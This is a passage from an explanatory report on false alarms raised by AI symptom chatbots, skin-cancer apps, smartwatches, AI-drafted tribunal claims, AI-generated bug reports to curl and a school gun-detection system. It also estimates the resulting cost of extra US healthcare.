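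MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports that melanoma was no more common among people with access to the app (0.26%) than among those without it (0.31%). Marlies Wakkee, who led the research, said the team was "a bit flabbergasted" by the lack of additional cancers. One possible reason is that the control group knew what the trial was about, which may have prompted them to have suspicious growths examined. If so, the trial would also understate how many benign lesions the app leads people to show doctors when they would otherwise do nothing.

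The trial also shows that people who sign up for a skin app differ from those who don't, even before they use it. Over the same period, 6.7% of participants had a claim for a cancer or premalignant lesion, compared with 2.4% of the customers who hadn't responded to the invitation.

A low-risk rating could in principle prevent a GP visit. The team asked 50 patients who already wanted to see their GP about a lesion whether they would still go after a low-risk rating, and half said they would stay at home. These are only stated intentions, and Wakkee's group is now checking what people actually do.

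### How accurate the app is

The extra claims for benign lesions are about what one would expect from an app that flags so many lesions. Jahn, Navarini and colleagues (2022), in *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, used SkinVision on 1,204 moles and similar spots on 114 Swiss patients at high risk of melanoma. The app flagged 224 of the spots, and dermatologists flagged nine. Each caught five of the six laboratory-confirmed melanomas. A patient who photographed every mole would have received about two alarms on average.

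Most tests of such apps have been easier than real use. Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, reviewed nine studies and found them small and poorly designed. In these studies, clinicians took the photographs and usually chose which lesions to photograph. The reviewers expected the apps to do worse with ordinary users.

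The technology has improved since 2019. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes a comparison in which a recent AI model classified 72.2% of lesions correctly, compared with 56.7% for the older type of network and 74.2% for experts with more than ten years' experience. Downloadable apps may not have caught up. ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) describes a Northwestern Medicine study that tested ten apps on photographs from nearly 200 patients. None of the apps met the accuracy benchmarks for both catching suspicious lesions and clearing harmless ones, and one missed all 20 melanomas.

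### Heart-rhythm alerts from watches

Watches raise far fewer alarms. They check for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that increases the risk of stroke and often comes and goes without symptoms. *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest study, the Apple Heart Study, which included 419,297 Apple Watch owners who said they had never had the condition. Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 of them (0.52%) got an irregular pulse notification. The rate among people under 40 was 0.16% (Muoio, *Apple Heart Study results*).

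Even if all those notifications had been false, more than 99% of the people without atrial fibrillation would have had no false alarm in about four months. SkinVision, by contrast, rated nearly a quarter of photographs as high risk. Much of the difference is due to the thresholds. Fitbit's algorithm, for example, raises an alert only after at least 30 continuous minutes of irregular rhythm while the wearer is inactive, so it misses shorter episodes. The Apple Heart Study can't show how many cases the watch missed, because only people who were notified got a patch to record their heart rhythm.

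The share of notifications that were correct depends on when researchers check them. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that 34% of the 450 people who returned a usable patch had atrial fibrillation while wearing it. But when researchers compared notifications with patch recordings from the same moment, 84% were correct.

The 34% is lower partly because people put the patch on an average of 13 days after the notification and wore it for only about six days, so it may have missed an intermittent rhythm. The 84% is probably too high for a first alert, because it includes only people who got another notification while wearing the patch, and they are likely to have more frequent episodes. So between a third and five-sixths of first alerts were probably correct.

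Smaller studies of older or sicker people found many more alerts:

- The EQUAL trial, *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026), randomly assigned 437 Dutch patients aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke to wear an Apple Watch for six months or to receive usual care. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that 37 people in the watch group, about one in six, made at least one ECG recording that was initially labelled atrial fibrillation. Doctors confirmed it in 20 of them (54%).
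- Tran, Filippaios and colleagues (2023), in *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches*, gave 85 stroke survivors a Samsung watch with a research app for two weeks. Fifteen got an alert, and ten of those had no atrial fibrillation on a patch worn at the same time.
- *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* followed 86 people who reported an alert about an irregular heartbeat and had no known atrial fibrillation. Most of the alerts came from home blood pressure cuffs, and only one person was alerted by a watch alone. Five of the 86 turned out to have the condition.

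Stroke survivors are much more likely than the average watch owner to have atrial fibrillation, but most of the people alerted in that study didn't have it. Over half of the 35 false alerts came from a noisy signal. When Tran and colleagues ran the same recordings through a newer algorithm, the false alerts fell to six.

Some newer watches also warn of possible high blood pressure. Because high blood pressure is much more common than atrial fibrillation, a larger share of alerts should be correct at the same accuracy. The wearer can check an alert at home with an ordinary cuff before calling a doctor.

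### The care that followed

Fewer than half of the people notified in the Apple Heart Study took the next step, although it was only a video consultation arranged by the study. Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019) reports that 945 of the 2,161 attended, and 658 of those were sent a patch. Some of those who didn't attend may have seen their own doctor or ignored the alert.

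EQUAL provides the best evidence on whether watches create extra care, because it had a control group. Emergency visits were no more common with the watch (5.9%) than without it (8.3%), and about the same share of each group had ordinary heart-rhythm monitoring (27.4% against 22.9%). With only 437 patients, the trial couldn't have detected a small increase. Two nurses also reviewed every recording within 24 hours and asked a cardiologist about suspicious ones, a service that people who buy a watch in a shop don't have. Few false alarms could therefore have reached a clinic during the trial.

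Studies without random assignment have found more care among watch users. *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (2024) compared 83 patients with atrial fibrillation who used a wearable with 89 who didn't. HealthDay's *Wearables Linked to Higher Specific, Informal Health Care Use in A-Fib* reports that the users had more ECGs, heart ultrasounds and ablations, which destroy small areas of heart tissue to correct the rhythm. These patients already had the disease, so their alerts weren't necessarily false. As with the skin app, patients who were more worried or had worse symptoms may have been more likely to buy a watch.

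Children may be a clearer case of unneeded visits, because most of these watches aren't designed for them. *Utility of smart watches for identifying arrhythmias in children* examined records of young patients who wore an Apple Watch for general heart monitoring and turned out to have no rhythm disorder. A quarter came mainly because the watch warned of a fast or irregular heartbeat. The researchers considered many of these visits unnecessary, but the study included only children who came for care, so it can't show how often an alert leads to a visit.

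False alerts may also affect how people feel about their health. In Tran and colleagues' study, stroke survivors who had false alerts rated their physical health lower after two weeks than those who had none, although their anxiety didn't change significantly. Nearly all of the decline was among the five people who had more than two false alerts, and some of them may have felt worse because of other heart-rhythm problems that set off the watch.

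Correct alerts also bring benefits. The watch in EQUAL raised the share of patients diagnosed with atrial fibrillation by 7.3 percentage points, and every patient with a diagnosis started a drug to prevent clots. The trial was too small to show whether this prevented strokes. *Cost-Effectiveness of Screening for Atrial Fibrillation Using Wearable Devices* (2022) simulated Americans aged 65 and over and found that screening with wearables was more effective than no screening. But many watch owners are younger and healthier than this group. According to Cedars-Sinai's *Smart Watch Benefits Limited by User Base*, most current users wouldn't be advised to take an anti-clotting drug.

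### What carries over to chatbots

The Dutch results are a reason to be cautious about any study that simply compares chatbot users with everyone else, because worried people probably use chatbots more often too.

For every 100 skin app users with at least one high-risk rating, about 8 more had a hospital claim for a benign lesion than among 100 similar non-users. This roughly matches the central guess that 10% of a chatbot's false alarms lead to an extra visit. However, these users averaged more than two high-risk ratings each, which lowers the rate per alarm, while counting visits that ended with the GP, which the claims leave out, would raise it. A chatbot's advice is also often conditional, unlike the skin app's high-risk message, which Freeman and colleagues summarise as "consult a doctor asap".

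The ratio of three benign claims per cancer doesn't apply to chatbots. It depends on how common skin cancer is among the app's users and on the app's threshold, which is the same for everyone until the company changes it. A chatbot has no single threshold. Owen's chatbot brought up glandular fever only after he said he was tired, and a different remark might have led it to reassure him or suggest a more serious illness. Researchers can measure a chatbot's specificity in a particular set of conversations, but that figure may not hold for other people or the next version of the model.

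Estimates of a device's specificity can vary widely. In studies that checked SkinVision against laboratory results, its specificity ranged from 27% to 83%. But once researchers have measured specificity in the right group of users, they can predict the number of false alarms from it fairly well.

A device's false alarm is also easier to resolve than a chatbot's. A biopsy can usually show whether a mole is cancerous, and an ECG recorded during an alert shows whether the heart rhythm is abnormal. No single test can rule out every serious cause of tiredness or headaches, so a chatbot's false alarm about these symptoms could lead to a longer and more expensive cascade of care.

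It is also harder to count the care that follows a chatbot's advice. Smak Gregoor and colleagues could look for claims about moles and check their matching of users to non-users against claims that the app shouldn't affect, such as those for varicose veins. Those were about equally common in both groups, which made the comparison more believable. A chatbot could lead to extra visits for any condition, including varicose veins, so researchers would have no unrelated claims to check against and would have to look for a small change in people's total use of care.

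## False alarms that clients bring to lawyers, courts and software maintainers

Chatbots also raise false alarms in law and software. In law, these are usually answers that wrongly tell people they have a claim worth bringing, while in software they are reports of security flaws that don't exist. Tribunals and software projects log everything people send them, so they can count the extra work more easily than doctors can.

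### A claim that was three days short

In Australia, a worker generally needs six months' service, counted to the day the employer gives notice, to claim unfair dismissal. Sadnan Khan started at the supermarket chain Aldi on 29 September 2025 and learnt on 26 March 2026, three days too early to claim, that he was losing his job. Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case* describes his application to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. In the AI-drafted papers, his service ran to the day the dismissal took effect, not the day he received notice.

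The Commission's staff pointed out the problem within two days. Shortly before the hearing, the member deciding the case wrote to Khan twice, quoting the law in plain English and warning that he would very probably lose. According to Information Age's *AI advice leaves worker $1,230 poorer*, Khan replied with more AI-generated emails that relied on the wrong date, and admitted only at the hearing that he hadn't worked at Aldi long enough. The Commission ordered him to pay A$1,230 towards Aldi's costs.

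The Commission's staff doubted Khan's alarm and, unlike Owen's doctor, who ordered tests despite similar doubts, tried to stop the case. But Khan could use AI to answer every warning in seconds. Other applicants seem to consult AI during proceedings. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026) reports that conciliators saw people return from breaks with more professional language and a changed position.

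### Invented citations are a separate problem

The best-known AI error in court is inventing cases, but Khan applied a real six-month rule to the wrong date. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, Lee (2026) found both kinds of error in American lawsuits against mortgage companies, where people without lawyers cite fabricated cases and repeat arguments that courts have long rejected.

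Anyone with access to a legal database can detect an invented citation by looking it up. Deleting the citation doesn't change how strong the underlying claim is. A filing can cite invented cases for a good claim or only real cases for a hopeless one, so the number of invented citations is a poor measure of how often AI misleads people about their rights.

### How many more people are filing

The Fair Work Commission has published the most detailed figures. The forecast for the latest year is the one its president, Adam Hatcher, gave in QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026), from the Queensland Law Society's magazine:

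| Year to June | Applications |
|---|---|
| Typical year before 2023–24 | 30,000 to 31,000 |
| 2023–24 | 40,190 |
| 2024–25 | 44,075 |
| 2025–26 (forecast) | 53,000 to 54,000 |

In *President’s statement*, Hatcher (2026) attributes the growth mainly to AI. Dismissal claims used to rise and fall with the job market, but they stopped doing so at about the time chatbots became popular, and the Commission now sees AI-generated language throughout the applications. About 40% of the applicants it surveyed said they had used AI. Commission members estimate that 50 to 75% of cases involve AI.

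Someone who uses AI to write a claim might have filed it anyway, just as someone who asks a chatbot before a doctor's appointment might have gone anyway. A rough calculation can test the president's explanation for the rise in applications. If applications rose from 31,000 to 54,000, about 43% of the current ones are additional. About 40% of applicants admit to using AI, so even if none of them would otherwise have applied, AI would account for slightly less than the whole rise. If 75% use it, AI could account for the whole rise if 57% of those users would not otherwise have applied. AI could more easily account for half the rise, which would require that share to be 28% if 75% of applicants use AI, or 53% if 40% do.

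The Commission's research suggests three ways chatbots could produce new applicants, summarised in Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026). Chatbots make applying less daunting, assess people's chances, and direct those who can't claim unfair dismissal to general protections. This part of the law covers dismissal for a prohibited reason, such as discrimination, and has no minimum period of service.

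The pattern of claims is consistent with this. Unfair dismissal claims were up 41% on the average of the previous three years, general protections claims over a dismissal were up 62%, and other general protections disputes were up 135%, according to Dynamic Business' *AI-written Fair Work claims are surging. Small businesses are paying the price* (2026). Hatcher said that most people who bring general protections claims over a dismissal haven't worked long enough to claim unfair dismissal. That may also have been true before chatbots, so the faster growth in general protections claims is better evidence than Hatcher's observation.

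Other countries have seen similar increases, but the evidence about the cause is weaker. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that the British backlog of individual claims also grew by 55%, to 64,000, and that judges blame AI for part of the volume and complexity. Australia's Federal Court assigned 861 cases involving self-represented people to judges in 2025–26, up from 477, but EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the figures don't link the rise to AI.

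### Better access to justice, or more false alarms?

Some of the new claims are good. A week before the Commission ordered Khan to pay, it ruled that a casual lecturer at Macquarie University, who had used AI to prepare his case, should have permanent part-time status. Dynamic Business says the legal test was fairly conventional and AI mainly seems to have helped him realise he had a case. Hatcher said in iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* that a chatbot that tells a dismissed worker within minutes that the Commission exists, and that the deadline is 21 days, "has to be regarded as a win in terms of access to justice".

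Hatcher also tried it, telling ChatGPT that he had been dismissed and giving it a few basic facts. In under ten minutes he had an application, a largely invented witness statement, and an estimate that he could expect A$15,000 to A$40,000. Someone who believed that estimate would have good reason to file.

*Pro Se Automation* (Shah and Levy, 2026) studied about 4.6 million civil cases in American federal courts that didn't involve prisoners. The share brought by people without lawyers had stayed near 11% for years, then rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. If the number of cases with lawyers had stayed constant, this rise would mean about 63% more cases without them. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found almost the same increase in the share in a separate analysis of 2.8 million filings.

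Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged essentially none from before chatbots and more than 18% of those from 2026 (reported in Reason's *Apparent Surge in Self-Represented Litigation Using AI*). They attribute the long stability before that to the task being too hard for most people (quoted in 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*). That difficulty kept out hopeless claims, but it must have kept out good ones too, because being able to draft a complaint has little to do with having been wronged.

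MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that some research finds AI has little effect on outcomes, while other data suggest that courts dismiss AI-drafted suits earlier and more often. If AI mostly helped people with good claims, we would expect their win rate to rise.

If more people sued and the success rate stayed the same, more people would win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of people without lawyers win. If 1,000 more of them sue, 30 more win and 970 more lose. As with emergency referrals, whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a lost case does compared with a wrong that nobody puts right. The 970 lost cases aren't all false alarms, since people without lawyers can lose good cases by arguing them badly.

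### What the extra cases cost

The Commission had about A$111 million in funding in 2024–25, or roughly A$2,500 per application. A simple claim costs less than that average, because the same money pays for large cases about minimum wages and conditions. But because the Commission expects its costs to exceed its funding by about A$15 million in 2027–28, much of the extra work will lengthen other applicants' waits. The Commission aims to issue 90% of reserved decisions within 12 weeks. In early 2026 it issued 85% in that time, missing the target for the first time in many years.

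American courts also have more to read in each case. Shah and Levy found that, in cases without lawyers, the number of documents and other entries logged in the first 180 days was 158% higher than in the years before AI, and that the cases weren't ending any sooner. Cascades occur in law too. Hatcher described AI-generated notices of appeal with many grounds, each of which the Commission has to address.

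The other party pays as well. According to the law firm Hall & Wilcox, one employer told the Commission's researchers that its contested dismissals had increased nearly tenfold since early 2024, and that companies were spending hundreds of thousands of dollars defending speculative claims. Employers have an interest in calling claims speculative, and a tenfold rise at one company is weak evidence of what is happening at others.

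Figures are much harder to find for clients who take a chatbot's opinion to a lawyer, because a first consultation that doesn't lead to a case leaves no public record. Lawyers who are paid only if they win have a strong reason to turn down weak claims. But a refusal is now less likely to end the matter, because the client can file with the chatbot's help instead.

### The curl bug bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and companies build it into phones, cars and servers all over the world. From 2019 the project paid a reward, known as a bug bounty, to anyone who reported a genuine security flaw. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 flaws, or about $1,100 each.

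Stenberg (2025), the project's lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine, a much lower share than in earlier years. About 20% were obvious "AI slop", plausible-looking text about problems that didn't exist. The remaining reports, roughly three-quarters, were neither genuine nor obviously from an AI, though he suspected AI in many of those too.

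Each report took three or four members of a seven-person team between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. There were 19 false reports for every genuine one, so the team spent about 30 to 230 hours on false alarms per real flaw. Some members had only three hours a week for curl, and a single bad report could take up all of that time.

The rewards made this worse. A report with a one in twenty chance of earning $1,100 was worth about $55 on average to its sender, who might have spent a few minutes with a chatbot. In its notice ending the scheme, curl blamed people who made up problems in bad faith, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. But Stenberg had written that many reporters thought they were helping, which makes them more like Owen than like fraudsters.

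Stenberg tried several other remedies before giving up on the bounty. He asked reporters to declare their use of AI. According to LWN, a news site about free software, this worked for three or four reports until people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. He also shamed them in public, which helped a little. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

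### From checking to repair

Even then, some AI-assisted reports were very good. Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, quotes a Swedish news report in which Stenberg counted more than a hundred that had led to corrections. The people who send these typically use AI to search the code and then check what it finds, rather than forwarding whatever the chatbot writes, as the senders of slop do.

In 2026, AI began finding real software flaws in very large numbers. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) put the year's total at more than 100,000 by mid-November, and reported that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI. Maintainers couldn't fix the flaws that quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed the public list of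 flaws found by Anthropic's AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that maintainers had received.

A correct report of a software flaw can take more of a volunteer maintainer's time than a false one. The maintainer can close a false report after a few hours, but a real flaw needs a fix, tests to check that the fix breaks nothing else, and a new release.

Reporting a real flaw that no attacker would ever have used is the software equivalent of overdiagnosis. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but that share stayed about the same while the total doubled, so the number of exploited flaws must have roughly doubled too. Maintainers can't tell in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, and a patch may be the reason a flaw never causes harm.

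Software maintainers still receive false reports. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* links to a report that Google paused its own bug bounty for open source software because most of the automated submissions weren't valid.

### A snack bag in Baltimore County

In all these cases an outsider brings the alarm, but in October 2025 a Maryland school system received one from software it had bought. A 16-year-old was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice and had been eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's AI system, which scans the school's security cameras for guns, flagged the crumpled bag as a possible weapon.

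According to the principal's letter to families, school administrators received the alert, and the district's security department cancelled it after confirming that there was no gun. The principal hadn't realised this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The student said that officers approached him with guns drawn. They handcuffed and searched him but found no weapon.

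The system for checking alarms worked quickly, but the student was still handcuffed because the alert had reached two groups of people and the cancellation stopped only one of them. The superintendent defended the software, saying its job was to prompt people to take a look. That is a reasonable description of the software, but the district also decided who received its alerts and whether anyone could call the police before the review was over. Owen's doctor had no such control over the chatbot Owen used.

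### The professions compared

| | Who pays for checking | Whether the professional may refuse | What a miss costs | Whether checking can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Patients and insurers | Yes, but refusing takes time and may bring blame | Untreated illness, sometimes death | Yes, through cascades and overdiagnosis |
| Courts and tribunals | Taxpayers and the other party | Only after considering the claim | Lost pay or rights, often for good once a deadline passes | Yes, mostly through legal bills and delay |
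| Software maintainers | Volunteers, with their own time | Yes, but they have to read the report first | An attack on anyone who uses the software | Hardly, though a bad repair can break things |
| School security and police | Taxpayers | Hardly, if the alert concerns a gun | Possibly a shooting | Yes, if armed officers do the checking |

How each profession responds probably depends mostly on who bears the burden of false alarms. curl's volunteers did every check in their own evenings, and they abolished the reward within months of raising the idea. Doctors don't pay for the tests they order, so they have much less reason to change anything. Tribunals bear the burden but can't stop accepting claims. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that an appeal judge in British Columbia warned litigants that there are limits to how much irrelevant AI material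 a court can hear, but a judge has to look at the material to know that it is irrelevant.

Fear of missing a real problem pushes doctors and police towards checking everything. A software maintainer who ignores a real flaw may also put many people at risk, but volunteer maintainers owe their users no legal duty like a doctor's, so they have little need to protect themselves with extra checks, as doctors do in defensive medicine.

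Medicine differs from law and software mainly in how much harm checking can do. Reading a false report about curl wastes an afternoon but doesn't damage the code. A blood test or a scan can turn up something else, which can lead to the patient having their thyroid removed. In Baltimore County, someone could check harmlessly by looking at the picture, and the harm came from a second check after the first had settled the matter. Doctors can usually check harmlessly too, by talking to the patient and examining them, as Owen's doctor did before ordering the blood count.

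## Estimating the total cost to society

False alarms from AI probably cost the United States a few billion dollars a year in unneeded visits, tests and follow-up care. A reasonable central estimate is $3.8 billion, but anything from $0.3 billion to $17 billion is plausible, largely because nobody has measured how often a false alarm leads to an extra visit. The visits people skip because of AI could be worth as much or more.

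### A first calculation

We can start with round numbers. West Health estimates that 66 million American adults have used AI for healthcare information. Suppose each of them asks about one non-urgent symptom a month, 30% of the answers are false alarms, and 5% of those lead to an extra visit:

> 66 million × 12 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 11.9 million extra visits a year

Suppose also that a visit costs $150, that 30% of visits include a $200 test, and that 15% of tests set off a $500 cascade. The average cost of an extra visit is then:

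> $150 + 0.30 × ($200 + 0.15 × $500) = $232.50

This gives a total of about $2.8 billion a year. Evidence can replace some of these numbers and at least put limits on others:

| Quantity | First calculation | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who ask AI about symptoms | 66 million | 61 million | 66 million | 72 million | Measured |
| Symptom questions per person per year | 12 | 8 | 12 | 20 | Inferred |
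| Share answered with a false alarm | 30% | 8% | 20% | 46% | Inferred |
| Share of false alarms that lead to an extra visit | 5% | 1% | 10% | 25% | Assumed |
| Price of a visit | $150 | $100 | $150 | $210 | Assumed |
| Share of extra visits with a test | 30% | 15% | 35% | 55% | Inferred |
| Price of the tests | $200 | $50 | $200 | $400 | Assumed |
| Cascade cost per person tested | $75 | $10 | $50 | $565 | Inferred |
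| **Extra visits per year** | 11.9 million | 0.4 million | 15.8 million | 166 million | |
| **Total per year** | $2.8 billion | $0.04 billion | $3.8 billion | $123 billion | |

### Where the values come from

The number of users is the most reliable value in the estimate. In the Pew survey that Yam reports, 25% of adults said they use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, which comes to about 66 million people. The Gallup and KFF surveys gave 61 million and 72 million, respectively.

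The number of questions is less certain. The earlier range of three to ten a year was an average across users, many of whom never ask about symptoms. According to Raynes and Maese, about 70% of adults have used AI. If each of them asked three symptom questions a year, as the Rutgers data suggest, the total would be about 560 million, or eight for each of the 66 million people who ask about symptoms. If the 49% of adults who had asked about health each asked ten a year, the figure based on Verasight's poll, the total would be 1.3 billion, or 20 for each person who asks about symptoms. One question a month, or 12 a year, is between these estimates. It also fits Gallup's finding that 61 million people had asked about symptoms in a single month.

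The 20% false alarm rate combines test results with an assumption that half of the people asking don't need a professional. It may be too high. In *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Alateeq, Alruhaimi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 403 people in Saudi Arabia who used AI for health, and only 32.8% said its most frequent recommendation was to see a doctor soon. If a third of all answers recommend a doctor, a 20% false alarm rate would mean that three in five of those recommendations are wrong.

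The prices are assumptions, although some evidence supports the high estimate for the price of a visit. Counsel Health's *Beyond legacy care*, a company white paper, puts the average cost of an emergency visit that ends with the patient going home at about $750 in 2021. If one in ten extra visits were to an emergency department and the rest cost $150 each, the average cost per visit would be $210.

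The first calculation uses a 15% chance of a cascade, which is close to the share of Medicare patients who had any follow-up after an unneeded ECG. But the ECG seems to have caused follow-up in only 2 to 3% of patients, so the central estimate uses $50 per person tested.

### The share of false alarms that lead to a visit

In the central estimate, each person who asks AI about symptoms gets 2.4 false alarms a year and makes about 0.24 extra visits to a doctor. EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* (2026) reports that 30% of surveyed people who use AI for health guidance said its advice had led them to get care. That 30% includes correct alarms and people who would have gone anyway, and the report gives no time limit, so 0.24 extra visits per person in a single year is close to the highest figure consistent with this survey. At the high value, where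 25% of false alarms lead to a visit, there would be 0.6 extra visits per person, which is hard to reconcile with the survey.

People who follow a symptom checker's advice to see a doctor may have already planned to go, so how often they follow it doesn't show how many extra visits it causes. *Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom* reports that about four in five of the users who got a recommendation were told to consult a professional. When asked how often they followed such recommendations, 27.7% said always and 59.8% said most of the time. In a Pew survey, 15% of American adults said they use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor, while 25% said they ask chatbots what is causing their symptoms. For many of those who ask only about causes, the chatbot may have little influence on whether they see a doctor.

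The 10% rate might also be too high because repeated alarms about the same symptom may lead to only one appointment. If the true rate is 5%, the total falls to $1.9 billion.

### Which numbers matter most

Changing one value at a time, with all the others at their central values, shows how much each contributes to the uncertainty:

| Quantity changed | Total at its low value | Total at its high value |
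|---|---|---|
| Share of false alarms that lead to an extra visit | $0.4 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Share answered with a false alarm | $1.5 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Questions per person | $2.5 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Cascade cost | $3.5 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Price of the tests | $2.9 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Price of a visit | $3.0 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Share of extra visits with a test | $3.0 billion | $4.6 billion |
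| Number of people | $3.5 billion | $4.1 billion |

The total depends most on the share of people who make an extra visit. The high estimate of that share gives a total 25 times as large as the low estimate does. Each percentage point adds about 1.6 million visits and $380 million. The share of answers that are false alarms has the next largest effect and could raise the total almost as much. The number of people, which pollsters have studied most, has little effect.

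The total is $43 million if every guess is set to its low value and $123 billion if every guess is set to its high value, but the guesses are very unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, we can combine them by taking the logarithm of each change in the total, adding the squares and taking the square root. This gives a range of roughly $0.3 billion to $17 billion. A trial that showed the extra-visit share to be exactly 10% would narrow the range to about $1.3 billion to $12 billion.

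The estimated total will also be too low if the people who ask AI the most health questions are the quickest to see a doctor, as in the earlier example of uneven use.

### Tests added to visits already booked

The total so far leaves out people who already had an appointment but got an additional test because of AI. The trial in Sichuan suggests 16 additional tests for every 100 patients who use a chatbot first. Assuming each of the 66 million people consults a chatbot before one booked visit a year, there would be about 10.6 million additional tests a year. At $250 each, including the expected cascade, they would cost $2.6 billion a year. The trial's plausible range of 7 to 25 additional tests per 100 patients gives $1.2 billion to $4.1 billion.

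Some of these tests would be worthwhile, so only part of the $2.6 billion is waste. There may also be savings elsewhere. Chen and colleagues estimated that patients who used the chatbot spent about 37 yuan more on tests but about 40 yuan less on drugs, though these estimates are imprecise. Patients with access to the chatbot were also less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but that result was only marginally significant.

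Doctors in the trial who saw patients with chatbot access did not change how they treated their other patients, so the total cost should rise roughly in line with the number of users. In the months after the trial, testing was still 1.6 percentage points higher among patients who had been given access, while the drop in prescribing faded. If the lasting difference in testing is a real effect, one conversation can lead to tests at more than one visit, and an estimate based on a single visit is too low.

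Patients may well ask for the tests themselves. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, surveyed Polish adults recruited mainly through Instagram. Of the 827 AI health users to whom the question applied, 420 (about half) had asked for additional tests. The proportion is probably far lower in the general population, because the sample was young and keen on technology.

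### The visits people skip

The Actuary's *AI in Health Care* compares AI advice with telehealth. A video appointment saves money if it replaces a clinic visit, but spending can rise if the convenience leads people to make more appointments. AI advice could have either effect.

If 14 million adults skip a visit each month, as Gallup's figure suggests, they avoid 168 million visits a year, worth about $25 billion at $150 each. With the smaller base of 66 million users, 9 million people would skip a visit each month, and the avoided visits would be worth $17 billion a year. Either amount seems to be much more than the cost of the extra visits, which would be $2.4 billion at the same price for the central estimate of 15.8 million visits.

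But this compares what people say with what a cautious model predicts. In the survey that EMARKETER reports, 37% of respondents said AI advice had led them *not* to get care, and 30% said it had led them to get it. If that ratio applied to Gallup's 14 million, about 11 million people a month would say that AI had sent them to a doctor, nearly nine times the central estimate of 1.3 million extra visits a month. Some of the gap comes from correct alarms and from people who would have gone anyway. But if we reduced the skipped visits by the same factor, only 1.6 million a month would remain, worth about $2.9 billion a year, and the savings would be about the same size as the cost.

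Survey answers about care also depend on the question asked. Among the 519 people in the Polish survey who had used AI before a medical visit, 14.3% said they had decided not to go when asked how AI had influenced them, but 27.7% said yes when asked whether they had ever given up a visit because AI suggested they didn't need one. People may also misremember when they skipped a visit. If Gallup's respondents included visits skipped over the past three months rather than the past 30 days, the true monthly number would be closer to 5 million.

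Some of the visits were only delayed. In Poland, more people said AI had delayed their decision to contact a doctor (18.7%) than said they had decided not to go. Other visits might not have happened even without AI. Raynes and Maese report that among recent users with household incomes under $24,000, 32% had used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit. eHealth's *Half of Americans Say They Turn to AI for Medical Advice* (2026) reports that 53% of insured Americans had avoided medical care because of its cost in the past year. Someone who couldn't afford a visit may tell a pollster they skipped it because the chatbot reassured them.

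The most important problem is that some skipped visits were needed. A skipped visit saves about $238, including the tests and follow-up that might have come with it. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, the harm would cancel the saving if one skipped visit in 420 made the patient lose a year of healthy life. Nobody knows the real rate, but Verily's assistant made this kind of mistake often enough to suggest that needed visits are not rare among those skipped.

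It would therefore be wrong to treat the $3.8 billion as a net cost, or to subtract $25 billion from it and conclude that AI advice saves the country $21 billion.

### Comparison with known costs

Americans already spend much more on low-value care than the central estimate for AI false alarms. Healio's *Up to $935B wasted in health care spending annually* (2019) reports an analysis by William Shrank and colleagues, who put overtreatment and low-value care at $75.7 to $101.2 billion a year and estimated that known remedies could save $12.8 to $28.6 billion of that. The central estimate for AI is 4 to 5% of total spending on low-value care, which seems believable. The all-high estimate of $123 billion would mean that chatbots had more than doubled that spending.

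Mammograms are a closer comparison because their false alarms also lead to follow-up in healthy people. *National expenditure for false-positive mammograms and breast cancer overdiagnoses* (Ong and Mandl, 2015) estimated the combined cost to the United States at $4 billion a year. According to The Hospitalist, false positives accounted for $2.8 billion of that and overdiagnosis for $1.2 billion, in women aged 40 to 59.

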